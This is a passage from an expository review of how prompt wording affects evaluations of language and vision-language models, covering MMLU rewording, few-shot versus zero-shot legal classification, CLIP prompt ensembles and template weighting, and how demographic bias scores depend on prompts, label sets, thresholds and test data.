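Ku changed the instructions but not the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of MMLU questions lowered six models' accuracy by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. It attributes much of this drop to models having seen the original questions in training. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for Ku's results, because the larger models' scores on the official LSAT, which appeared after their training data ended, were within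 3 points of their scores on the 1,037 questions.

### GPT-5.4 on contract clauses

GPT-5.4's predecessors were stable on the LSAT, but changing the prompt greatly changed GPT-5.4's answers on a legal classification task. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested whether models could recognise a covenant not to sue, a promise in a contract not to bring certain legal claims. About half of the 154 clauses contained one. The standard prompt from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, includes several solved examples. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time and was right on 53.9% of the clauses. A zero-shot prompt with only the rule, the clause and a request for "Yes or No" lowered the share of "yes" answers to 45.5% and raised accuracy to 92.9%.

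The prompt also changed how GPT-5.4 compared with other models. With the standard prompt, which includes the solved examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.1% and led GPT-5.4 by 42 points. GPT-5.4's zero-shot score was only 3 points lower than Sonnet's.

Simpson and colleagues inspected the individual replies and found that GPT-5.4 answered "yes" almost regardless of the clause, so the low score doesn't appear to be a marking error. But removing the solved examples changes more than the prompt's wording, and the model did well without them, so the result is a warning about few-shot prompts more than zero-shot ones. GPT-5.4 also scored only 36% to 67% on four other classification tasks with solved examples, while both Claude models scored at least 83%. Simpson and colleagues retested only the covenant task with a zero-shot prompt, so it's unclear whether removing the examples would help on the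 others.

They sell a rival system, which benefits from a low score for GPT-5.4, but they published the zero-shot result and warned against treating the low scores as a measure of the model's ability. They also corrected an error that supports Hua and colleagues' argument. An earlier version of the paper scored GPT-5.3 at 27% on 11 insurance scenarios because the test program cut off some replies before the answer appeared and counted them as wrong. The corrected score was 64%.

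### Evidence from late 2026

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), the most direct recent evidence on classification, compared prompt variants for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and for Jev, which returns a probability for every option. The standard deviation due to the prompt was 0.7 points for Jev and 0.8 for GPT-6 Luna. Repeating the same prompt gave standard deviations of 0.4 points for Jev and 0.9 for GPT-6 Luna, so for GPT-6 Luna the effect of wording was no larger than ordinary variation between runs. Jev's results show that a classifier can be stable without an LLM judge to interpret its answers.

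*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions in dilemmas, likewise found no statistically reliable shift in four models' behaviour across 262 paraphrased prompts. Two other models had first checked that each paraphrase kept the original's meaning and constraints. This is weaker evidence of stability than Ku's equivalence tests, since failing to detect a shift doesn't rule out a small one. The result agrees with Brittlebench, where clean paraphrases barely affected Claude Opus 4.5.

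Open-ended tasks may be less stable. *AlienBench* (2026) has models invent alien creatures and measures how far the results depart from familiar animals. Rewording the prompt changed the scores and only partly preserved the ranking of the models. The three LLM judges agreed closely on the overall score (reliability 0.91 out of 1), so disagreement among them is unlikely to be the main cause. These results are weak evidence about classifiers, because inventing a creature has no single correct answer and a new wording may steer the model towards a different kind of creature.

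Even the best models can be inconsistent on simple questions with one correct answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could solve the tasks, but not reliably.

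Factors other than prompt sensitivity contribute to the drop to 85.8%. A model that is right 97% of the time will be right on all four of its independent tries only about 89% of the time, even if the prompt never changes. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, adds that the variants may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording. Those changes can make the picture harder to read, however the question is worded.

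The exam also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if any of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Of the remaining wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where additional reasoning helped much less than it did with text and symbols.

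## What does averaging over many prompts fix, and what does it leave?

The usual way to make CLIP's scores less sensitive to prompt wording is to use a prompt ensemble, since better grading can't reduce that sensitivity. Radford and colleagues reported that their ensemble of 80 templates scored 3.5 points higher on ImageNet than the default template.

### Averaging the embeddings

To build the ensemble, the evaluator puts each class name into every template, runs all the phrases through the text encoder and averages the results for each class. Let $w_{pk}$ be the unit-length embedding of class $k$ in template $p$. The embedding for the class is then

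$$\bar{w}_k = \frac{\sum_p w_{pk}}{\left\lVert \sum_p w_{pk} \right\rVert}$$

The denominator scales the average back to length one. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) uses this version, while *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) describes a version without rescaling as common practice. Without rescaling, an image's similarity to the averaged embedding equals the average of its similarities to the separate phrases. Rescaling slightly favours classes whose phrase embeddings vary more across templates, because their average is shorter and is scaled up more.

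The ensemble adds no computation per image. For ImageNet, the text encoder processes 80 × 1,000 = 80,000 phrases, but only once. The program then compares each image with 1,000 class embeddings, as it would with a single template. A language model, however, processes the instructions together with the text it is classifying, so 80 prompts would take 80 runs for every text.

Averaging probabilities or taking a vote can give different results. In the toy example with two templates, the image is at 40 degrees, the "cat" phrases are at 20 and 10 degrees, and the "dog" phrases are at 65 and 60 degrees. The averaged "cat" is then at 15 degrees and the averaged "dog" at 62.5 degrees.

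| Method | Cat | Dog | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A alone | 97% | 3% | cat |
| Template B alone | under 1% | over 99% | dog |
| Average the embeddings | 15% | 85% | dog |
| Average the probabilities | 48% | 52% | dog |
| Vote | 1 vote | 1 vote | tie |

Template B favours "dog" by 0.074 in cosine similarity, and template A favours "cat" by only 0.033, so averaging the embeddings gives "dog". The softmax turns both differences into near certainty, so averaging the probabilities leaves the two labels almost tied. Voting does not take the size of the differences into account.

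The border between the classes is now at 38.75 degrees, halfway between template A's 42.5 and template B's 35. If the picture shows a cat, the ensemble has replaced A's right answer with a wrong one. Averaging compromises between the templates without using any information about which is right.

The choice between voting and averaging may matter little. El Khoury, Zanella and colleagues tested both on a model that matches sounds to text as CLIP matches images to text (*Leveraging Prediction Entropy for Automatic Prompt Weighting in Zero-Shot Audio-Language Classification*, 2026). The default template, "This is a sound of {class}", averaged 71.8% accuracy over five datasets. Voting among 35 templates gave 72.0%, and averaging their embeddings gave 72.1%. On a dataset of environmental sounds, both methods lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so even a large ensemble can do worse than one good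 template.

### The effect of the pool

An ensemble's accuracy depends on which templates go into it. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren and colleagues, 2023) compares the template sets that CLIP's developers wrote for each dataset with a general pool of 247 templates. The pool merges those sets with others written for a later model, so it includes templates for subjects such as satellite images, textures and cars. The table shows results for a mid-sized version of CLIP. The 11 specialised datasets in the last column include EuroSAT, Flowers and Pets.

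| Text for each class | ImageNet | EuroSAT | Flowers | Pets | 11 specialised datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 63.94% | 46.90% | 63.57% | 81.38% | 65.67% |
| "A photo of {}." | 66.37% | 47.85% | 66.84% | 87.74% | 68.13% |
| Templates written for the dataset | 68.31% | 51.60% | 71.23% | 88.91% | 70.67% |
| Pool, equal weights | 67.59% | 54.63% | 63.62% | 80.87% | 68.98% |
| Pool, weighted | 68.56% | 53.42% | 67.64% | 86.81% | 70.71% |

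Averaging all 247 templates with equal weights did slightly worse on Pets than the bare class names and about 7 points worse than "A photo of {}." The average includes templates about satellites or textures, which move the embedding of a dog breed away from pictures of dogs. The official set for Pets contains only one template, "a photo of a {}, a type of pet.", and it scored 8 points higher than the equal-weight average. On EuroSAT, however, the equal-weight average did best.

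*DEFTS* (2026) compared bare class names, a standard template and hand-made templates in CLIP. Zero-shot accuracy rose steadily as the templates improved. *DEFTS* also projected each image's embedding onto the space spanned by the text embeddings, then used labelled images to find the centre of each class there. Accuracy with these centres depended much less on the templates. This is some evidence that better templates improve the positions of the class embeddings within that space, while the space itself separates the classes about equally well whichever templates the evaluator uses.

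### Weighting the templates

If the problem is unsuitable templates, an evaluator could give them less weight, but would have to identify them without labelled images. Allingham and colleagues first scored each template by how similar the test images were, on average, to their closest class phrase. But this method ranked templates such as "a example of a person practicing {}." near the top for ImageNet. They suggest this happened because words like "person" are common in the training captions and because people appear in many of the test images, whatever the class.

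To correct for this, they subtracted each phrase's average similarity to 20,000 web pictures and to the test pictures, then turned the resulting scores into weights with a softmax. As the table shows, this mostly repaired the harm from the unsuitable templates. Across the study's 16 datasets, weighting raised accuracy from 66.06% to 67.44%, but the hand-made sets had already reached 67.29%. On Pets, the weighted pool still scored lower than the single template "A photo of {}."

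A second version, which keeps only the highest-scoring templates, reached 67.73%. Allingham and colleagues chose the cutoff for keeping templates by trying ten values and comparing average accuracy across the datasets. That comparison requires labels, so the extra 0.3 points are weaker evidence of how well the method works on a new task without labels.

The best template may also differ from image to image, as Volkov and colleagues found. *AutoCLIP* (Metzen, Saranrittichai and Mummadi, 2023) adjusts the template weights for each image without labels. It starts with equal weights and compares the image with the averaged class embeddings. It then makes one adjustment that gives more weight to templates whose phrases are more similar to the image, especially the phrases for the most likely classes. A preset limit keeps the weight from concentrating on a few templates. For photographs of food,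 the adjustment tended to raise the weight of "A photo of" templates and lower the weight of "A tattoo of" templates.

AutoCLIP beat equal weights in 840 of 990 combinations of model, dataset and template set, and its average gain across all 990 was 0.45 points. The gain grew with the number of templates, from 0.06 points with 4 to 0.57 with 200. It was largest on Pets (1.15 points), but on EuroSAT AutoCLIP did worse than equal weights by an average of 0.24 points. Metzen and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP's embeddings of satellite images carry too little information to show which template fits. In a test with one of the larger models, AutoCLIP added about 1.5 milliseconds per image to the 12.6 needed for encoding.

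These gains are small compared with the differences between templates, and they can depend on settings that an evaluator without labels cannot check. El Khoury and colleagues chose weights that make the model's predictions more confident, which raised average accuracy on the five sound datasets to 73.2%. One setting controls how closely the predictions must follow those of the default template. Making it ten times larger lowered accuracy to 71.3%, below the default template's 71.8%.

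### Descriptions and random words

An evaluator can also replace the templates with descriptions of each class. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 which features help to recognise each class in a photo. They turned the answers into phrases such as "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" and averaged an image's similarity to all the phrases for a class. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of four versions of CLIP by 3.2 to 4.5 points.

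However, they compared the descriptions with bare class names, not with a template or an ensemble. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with "A photo of a {class}" in both conditions. The version of CLIP that had gained 4.5 points then gained only 1.1 points on ImageNet, from 62.01% to 63.12%.

GPT-3 also made mistakes in its descriptions. It described jackfruit by its taste and smell, and for "Vespa", which in ImageNet means the scooter, it described a wasp. Roth and colleagues therefore tested whether the content of the descriptions matters. Their method, WaffleCLIP, replaces the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, using the same ones for every class. The table shows average accuracy on eight datasets for this method and several other controls.

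| Text added to "A photo of a {class}" | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| One random set of descriptions, shared by all classes | 58.16% |
| The class's own descriptions, with the words shuffled | 57.55% |
| Another class's descriptions | 55.03% |

Random text did as well as the descriptions on average, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the model used the descriptions' meaning. Roth and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from averaging over many phrases. Averaging may not explain the whole gain, because random text beat the plain template even with only two phrases per class to average.

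Giving a class another class's descriptions lowered CLIP's accuracy by 3.5 points, so the content of the descriptions does affect its predictions. With two other versions of CLIP, real descriptions beat random text by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Random text is best seen as a control, which a method said to add useful knowledge to the prompt should beat by a clear margin.

Naming the general subject of a dataset, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle", worked better than either. It raised the average to 58.96%, although Roth and colleagues could apply it to only five of the eight datasets. They then tested each dataset with the subjects of the others. On Pets, every wrong subject gave lower accuracy than the plain template, as expected if the meaning matters. But on EuroSAT, the correct subject, "land use", raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%, and the wrong subject "food" raised it to 47.81%.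 Most of the improvement on these satellite images therefore didn't depend on describing them correctly.

Roth and colleagues also compared these methods with an ensemble of 30 templates drawn at random from CLIP's 80. Average accuracy across 11 datasets was 55.01% with the plain template, 55.58% with the ensemble, 56.05% with the descriptions and 56.31% with the random text. The ensemble raised accuracy on EuroSAT by 5 points but lowered it on Pets by almost 2.

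### When a better average hides a worse group

An ensemble can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some kinds of picture. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A model that judges by the background will misclassify a waterbird on land. The relevant measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model is least accurate on. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the groups also differ by gender.

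For each image, the SAGE method picks the one of CLIP's 80 templates that gives the largest difference between the image's highest and lowest similarity to any class. The table shows averages over five contrastive image-text models.

| Method | Waterbirds: all images | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: all images | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 80 templates | 89.7% | 36.2% | 80.2% | 73.2% |
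| One random template | 87.8% | 40.1% | 79.8% | 74.9% |
| SAGE | 88.9% | 44.9% | 83.4% | 80.6% |

On Waterbirds, the ensemble had the best overall accuracy but the lowest worst-group accuracy, below even that of a random template, so an evaluator choosing by overall accuracy would have picked the method that did worst on this measure. SAGE raised worst-group accuracy to 44.9%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. With the oldest type of CLIP image encoder, SAGE's worst-group accuracy was lower than the ensemble's, at 41.3% compared with 48.4%.

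SAGE often works, but it is less clear why. With only two classes, the template with the largest difference is the one that gives the most decisive answer, whether right or wrong. Ye and colleagues argue that a template affected by the background will give the two classes similar scores. Yet in their theorem, a misleading background puts the wrong class far ahead, which would also produce a large difference. Better support comes from the results on CelebA, where templates that separated the classes more tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in all five models.

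### Ensembles as measuring devices

When measuring a model, the main advantage of an ensemble is that the score no longer depends on one arbitrary template. When Roth and colleagues drew different sets of 30 templates from CLIP's 80, the ensemble's accuracy varied by only about 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.7 on Pets. But those sets overlap and come from one pool. Replacing the official Pets template with the pool of 247 changed accuracy by 8 points, so stable accuracy within one pool is weak evidence of the accuracy another pool would give.

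The ensemble's score also doesn't estimate how well a typical template works. SigLIP 2's ensemble beat each of its eight single templates on ImageNet, and its score doesn't show the gap between the best and worst of them. That score is the right figure for a company that will run the model with the same ensemble, but someone who types one phrase will usually get lower accuracy.

Averaging over templates doesn't change the class names, so a name like "crane" stays ambiguous unless some templates supply context. An evaluator can also average over names. *Prompts for Image Classification*, OpenAI's list of the wording it used for CLIP, includes several names for some of the emotions in a facial expression dataset. *A Disease-Centric Vision-Language Foundation Model for Precision Oncology in Kidney Cancer* (2025) combined 20 templates with five names per class, and also drew single prompts at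 random to see how much the results varied. Averaging over templates or names doesn't add classes to the label set, so a picture whose true class isn't on the list will still receive a wrong label.

Many evaluators use CLIP's pool of templates instead of choosing their own. OpenCLIP, a widely used software library for contrastive models, includes the 80 ImageNet templates, and its *zero shot metadata* page also lists a subset of seven from OpenAI's notebook. Using the same templates makes results easier to compare, but the templates may suit some models better than others. In Allingham and colleagues' tests, the hand-made ImageNet set beat "A photo of {}." by 1.9 points for CLIP but by only 0.3 for LiT, a later model from Google. However, LiT may just be less sensitive to wording, since it scored about the same with the bare class name as with the single template.

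The history of these templates also weakens the claim that the results are zero-shot. According to Allingham and colleagues, people tuned the hand-made sets on labelled validation data. They, like Menon and Vondrick, put the time spent at about a year. Researchers usually report ImageNet accuracy on the validation images because the labels of the official test set aren't public. If the templates were tuned on those same images, part of the ensemble's advantage may come from a fit to the benchmark that won't carry over to new images.

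Tuning templates uses far less information from the labels than ordinary training does, so the inflation is probably modest. Comparing with the pool doesn't measure this inflation, because unsuitable templates also lower the pool's scores. Automatic methods don't fully avoid the problem. Ye and colleagues chose one template per image for SAGE after comparing worst-group accuracy with 1, 5, 20, 40 and 80 templates on Waterbirds and CelebA, the datasets they also use to report SAGE's results. Metzen and colleagues were more careful with AutoCLIP's limit on the weights. Although 0.7 worked better on average in a later check, they kept the original value of 0.85 for their main results and recommend 0.7 only for future work on other datasets.

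## Do bias scores for vision-language models reflect the model or the prompt?

A bias score measures how differently a model treats demographic groups. It may be the gap in accuracy between pictures of men and pictures of women, or how often the model gives each group an offensive label. When Ye and colleagues tested SAGE on Waterbirds, the choice of prompt template changed accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy more than it changed the average.

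The accuracy gap between two groups, like one model's lead over another, changes only if rewording the prompt affects the two accuracies differently. A bias score based on that gap can therefore be more stable than the accuracies themselves, or less stable if they move in opposite directions.

### Offensive labels and the word "child"

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested how often CLIP gives people degrading labels. The test, which also appears in the paper that introduced CLIP, used 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a dataset of faces labeled by race, gender and age. Of the 21 labels CLIP could assign, 14 combined one of FairFace's seven race categories with a gender, three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

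CLIP gave 4.9% of the pictures a non-human label. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the pictures of men and 9.8% of the pictures of women. The table shows the rates by race.

| FairFace category | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
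| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Black people received a non-human label about twice as often as the next group, while White and Indian people received a crime-related label most often. The two rates add up to 30.8% for Black people and 30.4% for White people. A bias score that counted all seven offensive labels together would therefore show almost no difference between these two groups, even though CLIP gave Black people non-human labels far more often.

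The rates also depend on how well the other labels fit. If "East Asian woman" closely matches pictures of East Asian women, "thief" will rarely beat it. If captions seldom mention that someone is white, "White man" may match pictures of white men less closely and lose to "criminal" more often. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they showed that adding one label can greatly change the results.

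People under 20 had received offensive labels most often, and none of the 21 labels was a word for a young person. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added "child" as a label and repeated the test. The table shows the share of pictures with a crime-related or non-human label for six of the nine age groups.

| Age | Original label set | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
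| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding the label "child" didn't change how closely CLIP associates any face with crime, because CLIP compares a picture with each phrase separately. Suppose a picture of a boy has a similarity of 0.23 to "thief", 0.22 to "White man" and 0.26 to "child". CLIP labels him a child, but would label him a thief if "child" weren't an option. The picture's similarity to "thief" is 0.23 in both cases. The offensive labels will return if a developer builds a classifier without "child" in its label set.

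The original 35.0% is also weak evidence that CLIP associates a third of young children with crime or animals more strongly than with childhood, because the original label set had no label for childhood. Both figures are correct for their own label sets, but they depend on the labels as well as on CLIP.

The scoring threshold also affects which biases appear. In another test, Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a set of 300 occupation labels, then kept every label whose probability passed a threshold. At 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

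The average probability among 300 labels is 0.33%, so the lower threshold admits labels that are only slightly more probable than average. This threshold can reveal weak stereotypes that don't appear in the top label. But a user who sees only the top label would rarely encounter them, so the two thresholds measure different aspects of harm.

### Gaps that come from the test data

Even with identical prompts, the choice of pictures and metric can create or hide a gap. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, had CLIP recognise objects in pictures of men and pictures of women, using the ensemble of 80 templates throughout. One of their metrics was average precision, which is based on the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. That share is

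$$\text{precision} = \frac{\alpha\,\text{TPR}}{\alpha\,\text{TPR} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of pictures that contain the object, TPR is the share of those pictures in which the model detects it, and FPR is the share of the other pictures in which the model wrongly reports it.

Suppose CLIP detects 80% of ties and wrongly reports a tie in 5% of pictures without one, for both men and women. If 20% of the men's pictures and 5% of the women's contain a tie, precision is 80% for men and 46% for women. The 34-point gap comes entirely from how often each group wears ties in the test pictures.

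Hall and colleagues removed this effect by using the same ratio of pictures for both groups, one with the object for every five without it. For objects such as "umbrella" and "dress", CLIP's apparent advantage on pictures of women shrank or disappeared. For "earring" and "helmet", the advantage switched to the other group. Averaged over all objects, the original method had shown no significant gender gap, but the corrected one showed that CLIP did better on pictures of men, so a flawed evaluation can hide a bias as well as create the appearance of one.

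Matching class names differently also changed the size of a gap, though not its direction. In a second experiment, Hall and colleagues tested a model trained on ImageNet's fixed classes on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of people and objects from around the world, and had to match its labels to ImageNet's. The disparity for Africa was larger when they used a list of 1,000 ImageNet classes than when they used one of about 22,000, possibly because the longer list offered closer matches. Since the model had fixed classes, the result is only indirect evidence about zero-shot classifiers.

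A zero-shot classifier can use the dataset's own class names, but these may mean different things for different groups. In the CLIP experiment, the single class name "base" often referred to a baseball base in pictures of men and to the base of an object in pictures of women. If the text encoder places "base" closer to the baseball meaning, CLIP will do better on the pictures of men for a reason that has little to do with how it processes images of men and women.

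### Subtracting a neutral prompt

Some pictures match almost any prompt about a person better than others do. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) found that in CLIP this tendency differs between demographic groups. Even with neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", the similarity between image and prompt was significantly higher for Asian women than for any other group and significantly lower for Black men.

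To measure how CLIP associates faces with traits such as friendliness, they subtracted this starting difference. For a picture $i$ and one template, the corrected score is

$$\Delta = \cos(i, \text{"a photo of a friendly person"}) - \cos(i, \text{"a photo of a person"})$$

They averaged the result over several templates. The invented numbers below show how the correction can reverse a conclusion.

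| | Similarity to "a friendly person" | Similarity to "a person" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.010 |
| Group B | 0.235 | 0.220 | 0.015 |

Group A has the higher uncorrected score, but adding "friendly" to the prompt raises the similarity more for group B. The correction works like contextual calibration for language models, which compares each label's probability with its probability for an empty input.

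Whether the corrected or uncorrected score is better depends on the use. An image search for "a photo of a friendly person" ranks pictures by uncorrected similarity, so the uncorrected score describes which people users will see. The corrected score isolates the effect of the word "friendly", which is more relevant to whether CLIP has learned a stereotype about friendliness.

The correction didn't remove all the differences between groups. Hausladen and colleagues used 18,000 synthetic faces in which race, gender, age, smile, lighting and pose vary independently. Age, gender and race all affected CLIP's associations, and pictures of Black women produced extreme values across ages and expressions. Because the other attributes stay constant when one changes, these results are stronger evidence of bias in the model than a gap on ordinary photographs would be.

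Non-demographic attributes mattered about as much. Changing a person's smile affected the scores more than changing their age did, and changing the lighting had about the same effect as changing age. If one group smiles more than another in a collection of ordinary photographs, a gap in "friendliness" scores could reflect the smiles, and rewording the prompt wouldn't reveal this.

### A border in the wrong place

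A gender gap can appear under many prompts even though the image embeddings contain enough information to avoid most of it. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, where three versions of CLIP classified people in 11,299 photographs as male or female from the whole face or from the area around the eyes.

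Each task used ten pairs of prompts, such as "a photograph of a male eye" and "a photograph of a female eye". The classifier answers "male" if a picture is more similar to the male prompt than to the female one. The best version of CLIP was right 95.5% of the time on whole faces. On eyes, it was right for nearly all the men but only about half of the women.

They then compared this rule with four classifiers that use labelled examples. One keeps the prompts but moves the border from zero to the value that best balances the two classes. The other three are support vector machines, which learn a straight border between the classes. One uses the similarities to the ten prompt pairs, one uses the image embeddings and one uses both. All five methods start from the same CLIP embeddings. The table shows the results for eyes with the best version of CLIP. The first two rows use prompts averaged into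 an ensemble.

| Classifier | Men | Women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, border at zero | 98.8% | 54.9% | 75.6% |
| Prompts, border moved | 82.5% | 87.6% | 85.3% |
| Learned from prompt similarities | 82.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| Learned from image embeddings | 84.9% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| Learned from image embeddings and prompt similarities | 85.1% | 87.1% | 86.2% |

Moving the border changed the gap from 44 points in favour of men to 5 points in favour of women. The reported uncertainty for the men's accuracy is about 8 points, so it isn't clear that women do better with the new border. Learning a border from the embeddings raised overall accuracy by less than one further point, which suggests that the main fault in the zero-shot rule was the position of its border.

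Low resolution explains little of the original gap. CLIP recognised women better from whole faces at a quarter of the resolution than from eyes at full resolution. Even with the border moved, accuracy on eyes stayed about 10 points below accuracy on faces, because the similarities for men and women overlap more on eyes.

These results show a limit to what an evaluator can learn by trying several prompts. For most of the ten pairs, accuracy was above 95% for men but often below 60% for women. The prompts share a badly placed border between the two classes, and averaging their embeddings doesn't correct an error they have in common. An evaluator who saw the same bias under so many prompts might therefore wrongly conclude that CLIP can't recognise women from their eyes.

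The bias is still real for anyone who uses the zero-shot classifier, which misclassifies almost half of the women. Moving the border also requires labelled pictures, so the corrected classifier is no longer zero-shot. The comparison shows where the error arises, which helps someone decide whether to fix the classifier or abandon the model.

### Searching with a paraphrase

Bias audits of image search often count how many men and women appear among the top results, so a paraphrase could change the score by changing which pictures appear. Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (*PRSM*, 2025) measured how much the results change by using CLIP to rank pictures by their similarity to captions such as "a photo of a young female academic", then repeating the search with paraphrased captions. The table shows the share of the top 100 pictures that both searches returned.

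| Change to the caption | All captions | Captions about women | Captions about men |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an image of" or "a picture of" | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| "an image of" or no opening phrase | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Whole caption paraphrased by Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 67% | 69% |
| Synonyms for both personal attributes | 63% | 68% | 65% |

Changing the opening phrase replaced about 11 of the top 100 pictures, while paraphrasing the whole caption replaced about 36. Part of the larger change may not be an error. Schlegel and colleagues checked a sample of the paraphrases by hand, but they acknowledge that synonyms don't always mean exactly the same thing.

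Results were slightly more stable for captions about men under full paraphrases and for captions about women under synonyms. Differences this small and inconsistent are weak evidence that paraphrasing disadvantages either group.

It's also unclear how much a bias score would change. If the first search returned 60 women and 40 men, replacing 36 pictures could leave anywhere from 24 to 96 women. The score could also barely change if the new pictures had a similar mix of women and men. Most of the captions also name a gender, so the test doesn't show whether a search for "an academic" would favour men under one wording and women under another.

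Schlegel and colleagues also report that the full rankings barely agree, with Spearman correlations of at most 0.04. This is hard to reconcile with the overlap in the top results. Two searches that share 89 of their top 100 pictures and 93% of their top 1,000 should usually rank the rest similarly too, because CLIP computes all the similarities from the same two caption embeddings. The correlation is also slightly lower for a changed opening phrase (0.024) than for a full paraphrase (0.030), although changing the opening phrase preserves much more of the overlap.

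A programming error could explain both oddities. The paper's formula applies the correlation to the ranked lists of pictures. If the program compared the pictures' ID numbers at each position, instead of each picture's rank in the two lists, even very similar rankings would give a value near zero. Whatever the cause, these correlations are poor evidence that CLIP's rankings are unstable.

### Gaps in generative models

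*Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) asked five generative vision-language models yes-or-no questions about whether the person in a picture has a certain trait. Rewording the question significantly changed the results for these models too, and the paper recommends that evaluators always use several wordings. One of its measures was the average probability of "yes". A wording can raise that probability equally for every group, so a change in the average doesn't prove that the gap between groups has changed.

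In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) gave four open models three tasks: to say whether a person has wavy hair, to name the person's race from a list of seven, and to say whether a face is visible. Each task had an original question and two rewordings. The table shows the difference in accuracy between pictures of men and women, in percentage points, for the three wordings in order.

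| Model | Wavy hair | Race | Visible face |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 13.0 / 12.0 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 5.5 / 2.5 | 5.1 / 4.4 / 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 25.3 / 31.3 / 32.3 | 2.8 / 3.7 / 3.3 | 6.1 / 6.2 / 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.8 / 3.9 / 23.6 | 4.1 / 4.6 / 4.5 | 2.8 / 2.6 / 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 9.6 / 10.2 / – | 4.2 / 4.7 / 3.8 | 7.2 / 4.8 / 6.0 |

In eight of the twelve combinations of model and task, the gender gap changed by less than 2.5 points. It was sometimes far more stable than accuracy. When classifying race, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 51.7% to 31.2% with the first rewording, but its gender gap changed by half a point. The rewording evidently lowered accuracy about equally on pictures of men and women, but the published gaps don't show which group did better, so a gap of similar size could have changed direction.

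The largest exception is Gemma on wavy hair. Its gap was 1.8 points with the original question, the smallest of the four models, but 23.6 points with the second rewording. Its overall accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.8%. Accuracy on the worse-off group stayed at about 65%, so the gap widened because the model improved on the other group.

By a different bias score, the same rewording made Gemma look fairer instead of more biased, because the difference between how often it answered "yes" for men and for women fell from 27 points to 7. The two scores can move in opposite directions if the model starts answering "no" to nearly everyone. Suppose 10% of the men and 40% of the women have wavy hair. A model that always answers "no" has no gap in "yes" answers, but it is right about 90% of the men and only 60% of the women.

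The second rewording is also a poor paraphrase because it doesn't say what "yes" means: "Classify hair texture as wavy or non-wavy. Output: Yes or No". Llama so often replied with something other than yes or no that Tan, Hu and Zhang left out its result. The jump in Gemma's gap is therefore better evidence of the effect of an unclear question than of the effect of ordinary rewording.

Changing the kind of answer had a larger effect on one dataset, Waterbirds, where the gap is between birds on water and birds on land. When the model had to answer "Landbird" or "Waterbird", the gap was 28.6 points for Llama 3.2 90B and 26.4 for Gemma 3 4B. When the prompt asked for a detailed description and a program searched the reply for keywords, the gaps fell to 2.8 and 3.1. Asking for a description may have led the models to identify the species instead of relying on the background. The keyword list included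 species names such as "mallard", so a model no longer had to know which species count as waterbirds.

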